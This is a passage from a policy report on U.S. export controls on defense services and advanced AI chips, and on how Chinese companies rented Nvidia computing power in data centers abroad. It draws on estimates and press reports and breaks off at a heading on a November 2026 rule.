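ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, called help to foreign intelligence a "murky area" under the current definition and described the proposed expansion as significant. Defense companies and trade groups objected that the new wording could cover too much and lengthen the wait for licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed ITAR Defense Services Expansion to Cause Licensing Struggles, Industry Says* (2024). The department had predicted few new applications, based partly on confidential submissions from companies. Those submissions may understate the number, because a company that did not consider its work a defense service would have had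 no reason to contact DDTC.

On the same day, BIS proposed its own controls on U.S. persons' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. To avoid double licensing, BIS would not have required a licence for activities that another department regulates, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain.

The US Department of State extended the comment period to October 15, 2024. It had not adopted the new definition by June 8, 2026, when § 120.32 still had the old wording.

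### Changes to the Munitions List in 2025 and 2026

The State Department can also change what counts as a defense service without changing the definition, by adding items to the Munitions List or removing them. When an item is added, help with it becomes a defense service. *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion* (Stagg, 2025) explains that the department revised 15 of the list's 21 categories in 2025 and added more items.

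In August 2026 the department published a rule removing from the list certain aircraft fitted with survivability equipment, which protects them from attack. The equipment stayed on the list, and KPMG (2026) notes that help with operating, repairing or modifying it may still be a defense service.

On October 1, 2026, the department proposed a broader revision, with comments open until November 30. According to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026), the revision would remove some items, rewrite definitions and let companies temporarily return a foreign defense article to its foreign manufacturer without a licence. Neither IANS nor Bureaucracy Times says which definitions would change, so their accounts do not show whether "defense service" is among them.

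The department announced in November that it also planned a general licence, which would approve some transfers to trusted governments in advance. On December 3 a senior official said the department hoped to move ahead "in the next month or so" (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). Officials have described the licence as covering defense articles, so a cloud provider can't assume that it will also cover engineering help.

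The October proposal could matter more to such a provider. IANS reports that items removed from the list would move to Commerce's jurisdiction. Commerce could still require a licence to export them or their technology. But help with using them would generally stop being a defense service, so a provider would seldom need a licence for the help itself.

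## Controls on end use and on chip buyers before November 2026

The EAR had no rule on remote access until November 19, 2026, so BIS relied on provisions about help for weapons programs, sales to particular companies, and conditions on the sale of chips. None of these required a licence for the Shenzhen company's ordinary commercial rental, in Virginia or in Johor. Some would have applied if the company had intended the work for a different customer or had tried to buy the chips.

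### Services for weapons and military intelligence

Section 744.6 is the EAR's nearest equivalent to the ITAR's rule on defense services. It binds "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under U.S. law, and anyone in the United States. The Chinese engineer in San Jose is therefore a U.S. person under this section but a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

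eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids U.S. persons to "support" certain activities without a licence. These include work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, with different country limits for each, and work for the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. BIS added military intelligence in January 2021 with *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, as the Export Control Reform Act required.

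"Support" covers any contract or service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these activities. Renting out computing time is a service, so § 744.6 can apply to a rental that involves no export. The provider must know about the project or the intelligence customer, but it doesn't have to know that its machines will make a difference to the project. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

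Suppose a provider learns from a support request that the Shenzhen company is training its model for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A provider in Virginia would need a licence to continue, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. A Malaysian provider in Johor isn't a U.S. person, so § 744.6 doesn't bind it, but an American engineer on its staff would need a licence to help with the job.

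Section 744.6 does not, however, stop a U.S. provider from knowingly renting chips to an army logistics unit or a civilian spy agency for work unrelated to the listed weapons or to military intelligence, although other rules might. Neither customer is a military-intelligence end user, which BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard.

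In July 2024, BIS proposed to close much of this gap. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have extended § 744.6 to military end users, military production and intelligence end users. In August 2026, § 744.6 contained none of these additions.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On May 13, 2025, BIS explained how these provisions apply to AI. It presented its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as an update to earlier advisory opinions, which include the 2009 letter to a cloud provider. The statement describes three situations that may require a licence when the model is for a company with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau:

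- A seller ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train the model.
- Someone changes the end use or end user of chips that a provider already has, knowing that the new use will be training the model.
- A U.S. person provides a service that may assist the training.

In each case, the person must also know that the model will be used for a weapon of mass destruction or military intelligence, so ordinary commercial training fell outside the statement, however large the model. This condition is easy to miss because it appears only in the introductory sentence. The statement sets no size threshold, although the National Law Review described it as announcing new end-use controls on training large AI models. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, traced the statement to the existing prohibitions on support by U.S. persons and on military-intelligence uses.

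The item about chips already in a provider's possession matters most for Johor, because BIS's older opinions did not settle whether a new cloud customer causes an in-country transfer. The 2025 statement suggests that BIS thought such a transfer could occur after the chips were delivered to a provider. If so, a Malaysian provider that knowingly used its chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence could need a licence, because the chips are subject to the EAR even though the provider isn't a U.S. person. But the statement doesn't treat every new account as a transfer, and its term "transferee" fits someone taking over the chips better than someone logging in to use them.

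A harder case is a general-purpose model with a few military customers. Suppose the Shenzhen company sells access to thousands of businesses and also to the Intelligence Bureau, and the provider knows this. Section 744.22 covers items intended "entirely or in part" for a military-intelligence user, and § 744.6 covers services that may benefit one. Read literally, these sections could require a licence for the whole training run because of the Bureau's share of the business alone. The provider might answer that it can't know who will use a model that doesn't exist yet, but that argument would be weak if the company had already contracted to supply the new model to the Bureau.

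BIS warned exporters not to "self-blind", so a provider can't escape the rules by avoiding relevant information. In separate guidance that day, BIS advised extra checks on data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the Shenzhen company's 125 servers would draw only about 1.3 megawatts. A large facility in Johor could still exceed the threshold, but the checks apply when a seller supplies the chips, which may be long before the Shenzhen company opens an account.

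BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to its Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule. This may have been the more serious threat to a Malaysian provider that § 744.6 did not cover.

### What an Entity List entry stops

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that the U.S. government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on it. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the committee needs reasonable cause based on "specific and articulable facts", and it can't use that section to list a U.S. person.

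An entry requires a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers when the listed company is a party to the transaction, for example as buyer or end user. Each entry specifies the items it covers, which may be everything subject to the EAR. It does not restrict a service that involves no such item. Suppose BIS listed the Shenzhen company with an entry covering all items:

| Transaction | Does the listing require a licence? |
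|---|---|
| A seller delivers 1,000 H100s to the company in Johor | Yes |
| A provider in Virginia emails the company a private operating manual | Yes, even though the manual is only EAR99 |
| A provider in Virginia rents the company computing time | No |
| The company's San Jose office sends the trained model from Virginia to Shenzhen | Probably |
| An engineer in Shenzhen downloads the model from Virginia | Unclear, because BIS's 2009 reasoning leaves nobody as the exporter |
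| A Malaysian provider rents the company computing time in Johor | No, unless the company counts as a new end user of the chips |

The listing could therefore restrict the company's ability to take home a model it trains in Virginia, but not the training itself. If the company trains the model in Johor, the listing might not restrict taking it home either, because a model of this size trained in Malaysia is probably outside the EAR.

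BIS could put more pressure on the Johor provider by listing the provider itself. Suppliers would then need licences to send it new chips, spare parts or software subject to the EAR. The provider could still rent out the machines it already had, since a listing doesn't require a foreign company to close its customers' accounts.

Listed companies can also have unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but it suspended that rule in November. The suspension now runs through January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The suspension matters less for AI chips, because a separate requirement already depends on the buyer's ultimate parent.

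### The headquarters test

That requirement took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS put it in § 744.23, among its end-use and end-user controls, and applied it to both the upper and lower tiers of advanced chips.

The test applies to the company that receives the chips, not to the customers who use them later. If a subsidiary of a cloud company based in Shenzhen, China, orders H100s for a server hall in Johor, the seller needs a licence. If a Malaysian-owned company orders the same chips for a server hall in Johor, the test doesn't apply, and the buyer can rent all of them to the Shenzhen company.

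In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for upper-tier chips. The rule also moved the existing headquarters requirement for those chips into § 742.6, as part of the worldwide requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too.

BIS took a year to answer publicly. It had promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement, but no replacement had appeared by June 5, 2026, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required U.S. approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In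 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the finding to change little in practice because the office can't force BIS to enforce anything.

Meanwhile, overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms reportedly bought hundreds of thousands of chips. Even 200,000 would be 200 times the number in the Shenzhen company's rental. The estimate comes from one unnamed source in the chip supply chain, cited in a Reuters report that Tolomia (2026) relays in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. Tolomia gives no breakdown by buyer or model.

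It is also unclear how much of this trade came from honest confusion. The National Law Review wrote in 2025 that the chip controls that predated the Diffusion Rule remained in effect. Nvidia told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. Server makers and resellers may not have received similar letters, which could explain how chips reached buyers that Nvidia knew it could not supply without a licence. Tolomia does not say which sellers were involved.

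In guidance published on May 31, 2026, BIS reasoned that the headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered the requirement. On this view, a seller that had supplied a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence during the previous year had broken the rules. Crowell & Moring (2026) advised companies reviewing past sales to consider whether to disclose violations voluntarily.

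The guidance could have caused problems for data centers already running the chips, because the EAR generally forbid anyone who knows that an item was exported in violation of the rules to use, store or service it. BIS therefore added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using or servicing their chips if they otherwise complied with the EAR.

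BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A company that hosts another firm's servers without knowing how that firm obtained them seems to qualify. A Chinese company's subsidiary that bought the chips itself may run a genuine data center, but if it took part in an unlicensed purchase, its conduct is arguably inconsistent with the EAR. The assurance covers continued operation but not the original sale, so a seller can't rely on it.

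The guidance set no new condition on renting chips from a provider in Johor. If that provider was Chinese-owned and had bought its chips without a licence, its right to keep running them depended on what the undefined phrase meant.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

When BIS introduced the headquarters test, it asked for comments by December 18, 2023, on possible restrictions on infrastructure providers. The Commerce Department's next proposal on cloud computing, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), dealt with identifying customers. It implemented a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and part of an October 2023 order on AI, and was not part of the EAR.

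The proposal would have required U.S. providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training runs. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), it would also have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit or set conditions on accounts for customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

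Two policy trackers indicate that the department has not adopted the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no action after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists it as not enacted. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training.

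If the proposal had become law, a provider in Virginia would have had to verify the Shenzhen company's identity. That would not have stopped the rental, because a real company with valid papers can pass an identity check. To stop it, the Secretary would also have had to restrict such customers. In Johor, the duty would have covered a Malaysian company that resold a U.S. provider's computing time, but not one that rented out its own chips.

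Requiring providers to identify their customers could still have made § 744.6 more effective. That section depends on what a provider knows, and BIS had told providers in 2009 that they didn't need to check their customers' nationality. A provider that had to collect and verify names would have found it harder to deny knowing that a customer worked for Chinese military intelligence.

### Conditions on data centers and their chips

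BIS could also regulate cloud providers through the chips they wanted to buy. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created Data Center VEU, an advance approval for trusted data centers. Suppliers could send advanced chips to an approved operator without getting a licence for each shipment. The program covered countries for which the chips needed a licence, except those in D:5. The chips did not yet need a licence for Malaysia, so a Malaysian-owned provider in Johor had no reason to apply.

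The approval did not allow an operator to make in-country transfers, except by moving chips between its own approved sites. BIS therefore probably didn't consider ordinary cloud customers to be end users of the chips in 2024. If every new customer were a new end user, a public cloud company would make a forbidden transfer each time someone opened an account, and it could hardly operate under the approval.

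The AI Diffusion Rule addressed cloud use more directly. One of its licence exceptions let buyers in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories receive chips without a licence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that, to use the exception, buyers had to promise not to rent the chips to companies located or headquartered elsewhere for training certain models unless BIS agreed. The promise covered only models large enough for entry 4E091, and the Shenzhen company's model is far below that threshold.

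The rule also added a "red flag", or warning sign, to BIS's advice for exporters. In BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the red flag arises when a provider helps train a model of that size for a company headquartered outside the same group. Hogan Lovells explain that when such a company's U.S. subsidiary does the training, the provider should ask whether the customer plans to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needs one. BIS was concerned that the finished weights would leave the country, so the red flag didn't in itself forbid the training.

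A provider in Malaysia, which was not in the partner group, could have used another exception, for small orders. It allowed one buyer to receive chips with up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so 1,000 of them come to about 15.8 million. A Malaysian-owned provider could therefore have received the whole cluster without a licence if the exporter notified BIS of the larger shipments. None of the promises that Hogan Lovells lists for this exception restricts ordinary commercial rentals by Chinese companies.

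These cloud terms had no practical effect because BIS dropped enforcement two days before companies had to start complying. Even if enforced, they would not have restricted the Shenzhen company's 90-day job.

### Screening remote users in 2026

In January 2026 BIS set stricter terms for chips going to China itself. It introduced a case-by-case review, which covers the H100, and to qualify for it exporters had to collect information about who would use the chips over a network.

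Under BIS's conditions, the exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers. The exporter must also list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. Military users, companies on the Entity List and certain other barred parties may not have remote access to the chips, so being on the Entity List does stop a company from renting at least these chips.

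A buyer that runs a cloud service must also control what its customers produce. Without BIS authorization, it may not transfer a model trained on the chips to an end user that the licence application did not disclose. It may not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These terms cover the user, the use and the resulting model, whereas the earlier opinions mainly concerned whether an item moved.

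Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent them to the Shenzhen company. The exporter must name the Shenzhen company in its application, and BIS can consider this before deciding. If BIS approves, the ordinary commercial training can go ahead. If a different Chinese customer arrives after the application, the Shanghai provider would need BIS's permission before giving that customer its trained model.

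The certifications depend heavily on the buyer's honesty, because the exporter gets much of the information from the Chinese company that wants the chips. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but a false customer name may be hard to detect from Washington.

The conditions would not have covered either version of the rental. They apply only to exports to users in China or Macau, and the chips in Virginia had never left the United States. BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for H100 purchases by a Malaysian-owned provider in Johor, so the provider had no application in which to name its remote users. Until November 2026, a Chinese data center applying under this policy had to disclose the Shenzhen company as a customer, but a Malaysian one could rent the company the same chips without telling BIS.

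## Regulatory arbitrage: renting what may not be bought

Regulatory arbitrage means using a lawful route to get something that a rule blocks by another route. For example, until November 2026 the Shenzhen company needed no licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor, but it would have needed one to buy the same chips for delivery there. Large Chinese technology companies made similar rental deals, including one for 15,000 chips.

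### Arbitrage, smuggling and false statements

Smuggling chips into China was illegal throughout, and so was lying to get them. Suppose a Malaysian-owned provider buys the 1,000 H100s. Keeping them in Johor and renting them to the Shenzhen company is arbitrage, while sending the servers to Shenzhen without a licence is smuggling. If the provider were instead a subsidiary of a Chinese company and lied to the seller about its ownership, the purchase would be unlawful even if the chips never left Johor.

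In late July 2026 BIS's enforcement staff began to review how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the staff were compiling one list of countries where black markets move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote access was legal.

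A few days before the review, a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, of both illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the Thai party had bought the chips lawfully and kept them, Moonshot's remote use would have broken no export rule. The claim of illegality, which remains unproven, therefore depends on how the chips were acquired.

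The Chinese business magazine Caijing described the law in much the same way in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the rising risks of using Southeast Asian computing power. It said that renting there was mostly legal, but that a company broke U.S. rules if it hid its ownership behind a shell company, gave the provider false papers or moved the chips to China. It also counted any unlicensed rental by a company on the Entity List as a violation. That went further than the regulations did, because a listing restricts transactions in items, and BIS had advised that computing time is not an item.

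Malaysian law did not stop the rentals either. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune (2025). The ministry added that circumventing export controls was illegal. Three months earlier, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in cases that Fortune said were reportedly linked to the transfer of Nvidia chips to China.

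### Rentals from U.S. cloud companies

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle for use inside the United States, according to TweakTown's *Loophole*, which cites the technology news site The Information. The Information's sources also described similar moves by China Telecom. The original report, Gardizy's *China's Nvidia Loophole*, explained that Chinese companies could also buy chips if the chips stayed in the United States. Osawa and Holmes reported for the same site, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centers outside China.

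Other customers went through intermediaries. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases and found at least 11 state-linked entities seeking restricted U.S. technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) and reached it through Chinese companies, according to the Reuters report carried by VOA, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*.

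Some of these purchases were small. Shenzhen University paid about $28,000 for an AWS account with access to A100 chips and their successor, the H100. A server with eight A100s cost about $10 an hour to rent in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited by GZERO Media. At that price, $28,000 would have rented one server for less than four months.

An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a tender for 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips in total. A company in Hefei won the tender, but Reuters could not determine which cloud provider it used, so the provider may not have been American. Two months after the institute issued the tender, BIS put the university on the Entity List, partly for acquiring U.S. quantum technology that could help China's military.

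A tender shows what a buyer wanted, but the purchase may not have happened. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS computing for its own language model, but a spokesperson told Reuters that the lab had not gone ahead with the plan.

Renting through an intermediary did not change whether the rental was an export, but it could affect what the cloud company knew, and the restrictions on helping weapons programs depend on that knowledge. AWS, for example, might see only a reseller's name on an account that a university was using.

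### Rentals from data centers in Asia and Europe

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies had moved AI training offshore, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia (reprinted in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). Chinese companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was an exception. It trained at home and had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans.

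The Wall Street Journal traced one set of chips from seller to user. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Indosat was not a Chinese company, so the headquarters test did not apply to its purchase. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owned a third of Aivres's parent, but that was below the 50 percent threshold in BIS's suspended affiliates rule. The chips that INF Tech used were in Jakarta, so PC Gamer's statement that they "made their way to China" is misleading.

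ByteDance rented chips in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company, through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. The deal brought in 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The headquarters test applied to Nscale because it bought the chips, and not to Spring, which only rented them.

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider. Tan (2026) dates the deal to December 2025 in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. A year later, Nscale had about $3 billion of agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The agreements were at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), so the total overstates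 what the customers were already using.

*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported on November 6 that Moonshot was also looking to Europe for access to chips, through neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to run its models, but it also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Later that month it dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia after BIS announced its new rule on data centers, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

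All the chips in the table belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100 and H200.

| Customer | Location and provider | Chips | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia, Indosat | About 2,300 | In use by November 2025 | Tan |
| ByteDance, through Spring | Norway, Nscale | 2,304 | Provided most of Nscale's 2025 revenue | Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* |
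| Tencent | Japan, a local provider | 15,000 | Agreed in December 2025 | Tan |
| Tencent | Indonesia, Nscale | About 6,000 | Planned as of December 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | $150 million of access | Dropped in November 2026 | The Information |

### Carrying the data to the chips

In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data there and planned to take the finished model home.

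Sending 80 terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 74 days, so carrying the drives could save a lot of time. Carrying them did not change how the EAR applied, which depended on how the data center had obtained its servers. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

The Financial Times reported that China's own rules bar large Chinese technology companies from moving private data out of the country. A company that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese client's records therefore has to do that training in China, on whatever chips it has there.

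### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a case where rental and smuggling may overlap. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), U.S. officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, though their suspicion does not prove that it did. Megaspeed was free to rent chips to Chinese customers if it could lawfully buy them and kept them in its data centers, but sending them to China without a licence would be smuggling.

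A seller would have trouble telling from an order whether the chips will be rented out or smuggled. A cloud company with many Chinese customers has a genuine reason to buy more chips than its home market needs, and a smuggler could give the same reason. An investigator would have to check the serial numbers of the delivered chips against the machines in the racks.

The case drew wide attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had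 no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. Neither statement establishes what Megaspeed did with its chips.

Chinese AI companies expected the scandal to lead to tighter rules on remote use. Three people familiar with the matter said the companies were trying to rent capacity abroad first, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The article was published four days before BIS announced its rule.

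### Why companies rented abroad

Price was probably not the main reason. The Financial Times report that GZERO Media relayed put the cost of renting an eight-A100 server in China at about $6 an hour, well below the U.S. price. Renting is also not obviously cheaper than owning. Indosat paid roughly $43,000 per chip for its racks, while Tencent's Japanese deal comes to $80,000 per chip, though the comparison is rough because rent also has to cover electricity, buildings and repairs. According to ForkLog's *Media*, a summary of another Financial Times report, employees of iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company that the United States had sanctioned, called renting A100s costly but workable.

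The generation of the chips mattered more. Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to Chinese customers, and BIS reportedly capped licences for the older H200 at 75,000 chips per customer. King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that rentals had no such cap. A B200, which is a Blackwell chip, has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 would equal about 37,500 H100s. Training abroad rose steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In 2026 Chinese companies began negotiating for remote use of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware.

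Chinese developers were also short of computing power. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much as the entire Chinese AI industry. A renter could use a data center that someone else had already built and connected to the power grid. Johor's contracted data-center capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to research cited by Caijing. But renting was not always immediate, as Indosat bought its racks only after securing its Shanghai customer.

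Tan writes that Chinese companies have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing power under contracts of five to seven years, which could cover most of a chip's useful life. These customers could still lose access if the law changed, a risk they would not face if they owned the chips and kept them in Shenzhen.

This worked only because the data centers could get the chips. The headquarters test applied only to the buyer, so a local company could buy chips that its largest customer could not and pay for them with that customer's rent.

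Nvidia denied that this was an oversight. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, a company spokesperson said that the export rules "by design" let companies build and run clouds outside the controlled countries. BIS did choose to let companies in those places buy chips, but that does not mean it wanted them to serve Chinese customers. In 2023, BIS had said that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing power.

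### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

Nobody outside the industry has a reliable count of how much computing power Chinese firms rent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese-headquartered firms, and none would answer. So researchers have to estimate the amount from press reports, tenders and chip sales. They measure it in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed with that of an H100.

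In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria set a plausible range for each known project and for groups of American, European and Asian data centers. Zakaria added a multiplier for undiscovered deals, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from all these ranges. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the 2.8 million ChinaTalk attributed to China in total. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle.

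The estimate covers all remote access, including clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for themselves, so it overstates rentals. The multiplier is also a judgement, since nobody can measure what remains undiscovered. A second ChinaTalk article reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI companies need. This agreement supports the total, but it is not evidence for the share that came from abroad.

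King set an upper and a lower bound instead. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 and subtracted chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to the leading U.S. AI developers. That left an estimated 9 million available to rent, and Chinese companies would reach that figure only if they rented them all. For the lower bound, King added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported and got 670,000. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound.

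| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King | Chips that Chinese companies rent | Near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| ChinaTalk | Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

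Remote access was probably a larger source of computing power than smuggling, but the ranges of the estimates overlap too much to be sure. The percentage increase from remote access also depends on how much computing power China already had. King wrote that a million H100-equivalents would raise China's computing power by at least 80 percent. By ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China, which include smuggled ones, the increase would be about 56 percent.

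ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems mistaken for a job inside one data center, because the heavy traffic between the chips stays in the building. The Financial Times' sources also said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models this way.

According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot thinks the gap between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost remote access to chips entirely. The sources' interests are unclear, and Moonshot may find other chips. But the forecast suggests how much the company relied on rented chips, and it implies that losing them would slow the company rather than stop it.

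### Whether providers could see and stop the work

Some people argue that renting is less harmful than smuggling, because a provider can watch the customer and cut off access, while a chip that reaches Shenzhen can stay in use there for years. Tan adds that U.S. law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, so Washington might learn from rentals what Chinese developers are doing. Tan suspects this is why Chinese companies prefer data centers in other countries. If so, the customers most worth watching will tend to avoid American data centers.

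Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia supports the claim that access can be stopped. The company gave up the chips within days of Washington announcing a rule, which would not have happened if the chips had been in a warehouse in Beijing.

There is much less evidence that providers were monitoring their customers. Cloud companies have the technical means to see what customers run, but Tan reports that they generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. BIS had told them in 2009 that they did not need to check nationality. Nvidia says it evaluates every cloud partner before supplying it, but this evaluation does not show who uses the chips afterwards.

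Customers with military links were also looking for rentals. Reuters reported that Beihang University, which is under U.S. sanctions and has a history of defense research, issued a tender to rent computing power at the level of Nvidia's H200. The tender doesn't show whether the university found a supplier or whether the supplier asked what the work was for.

Small and large rentals raise different problems. A provider may know almost nothing about a university that spends $28,000 through a reseller. Nscale could hardly have overlooked ByteDance, which brought in 73 percent of its revenue, though Nscale's filing for a U.S. stock market listing did not name the customer. Nscale had little reason to close the account, since the rental was legal and it would have lost most of its sales.

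Even an attentive provider may act too late. It can close an account during a training run and keep the chips, but it can't recall a model the customer has already downloaded.

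## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

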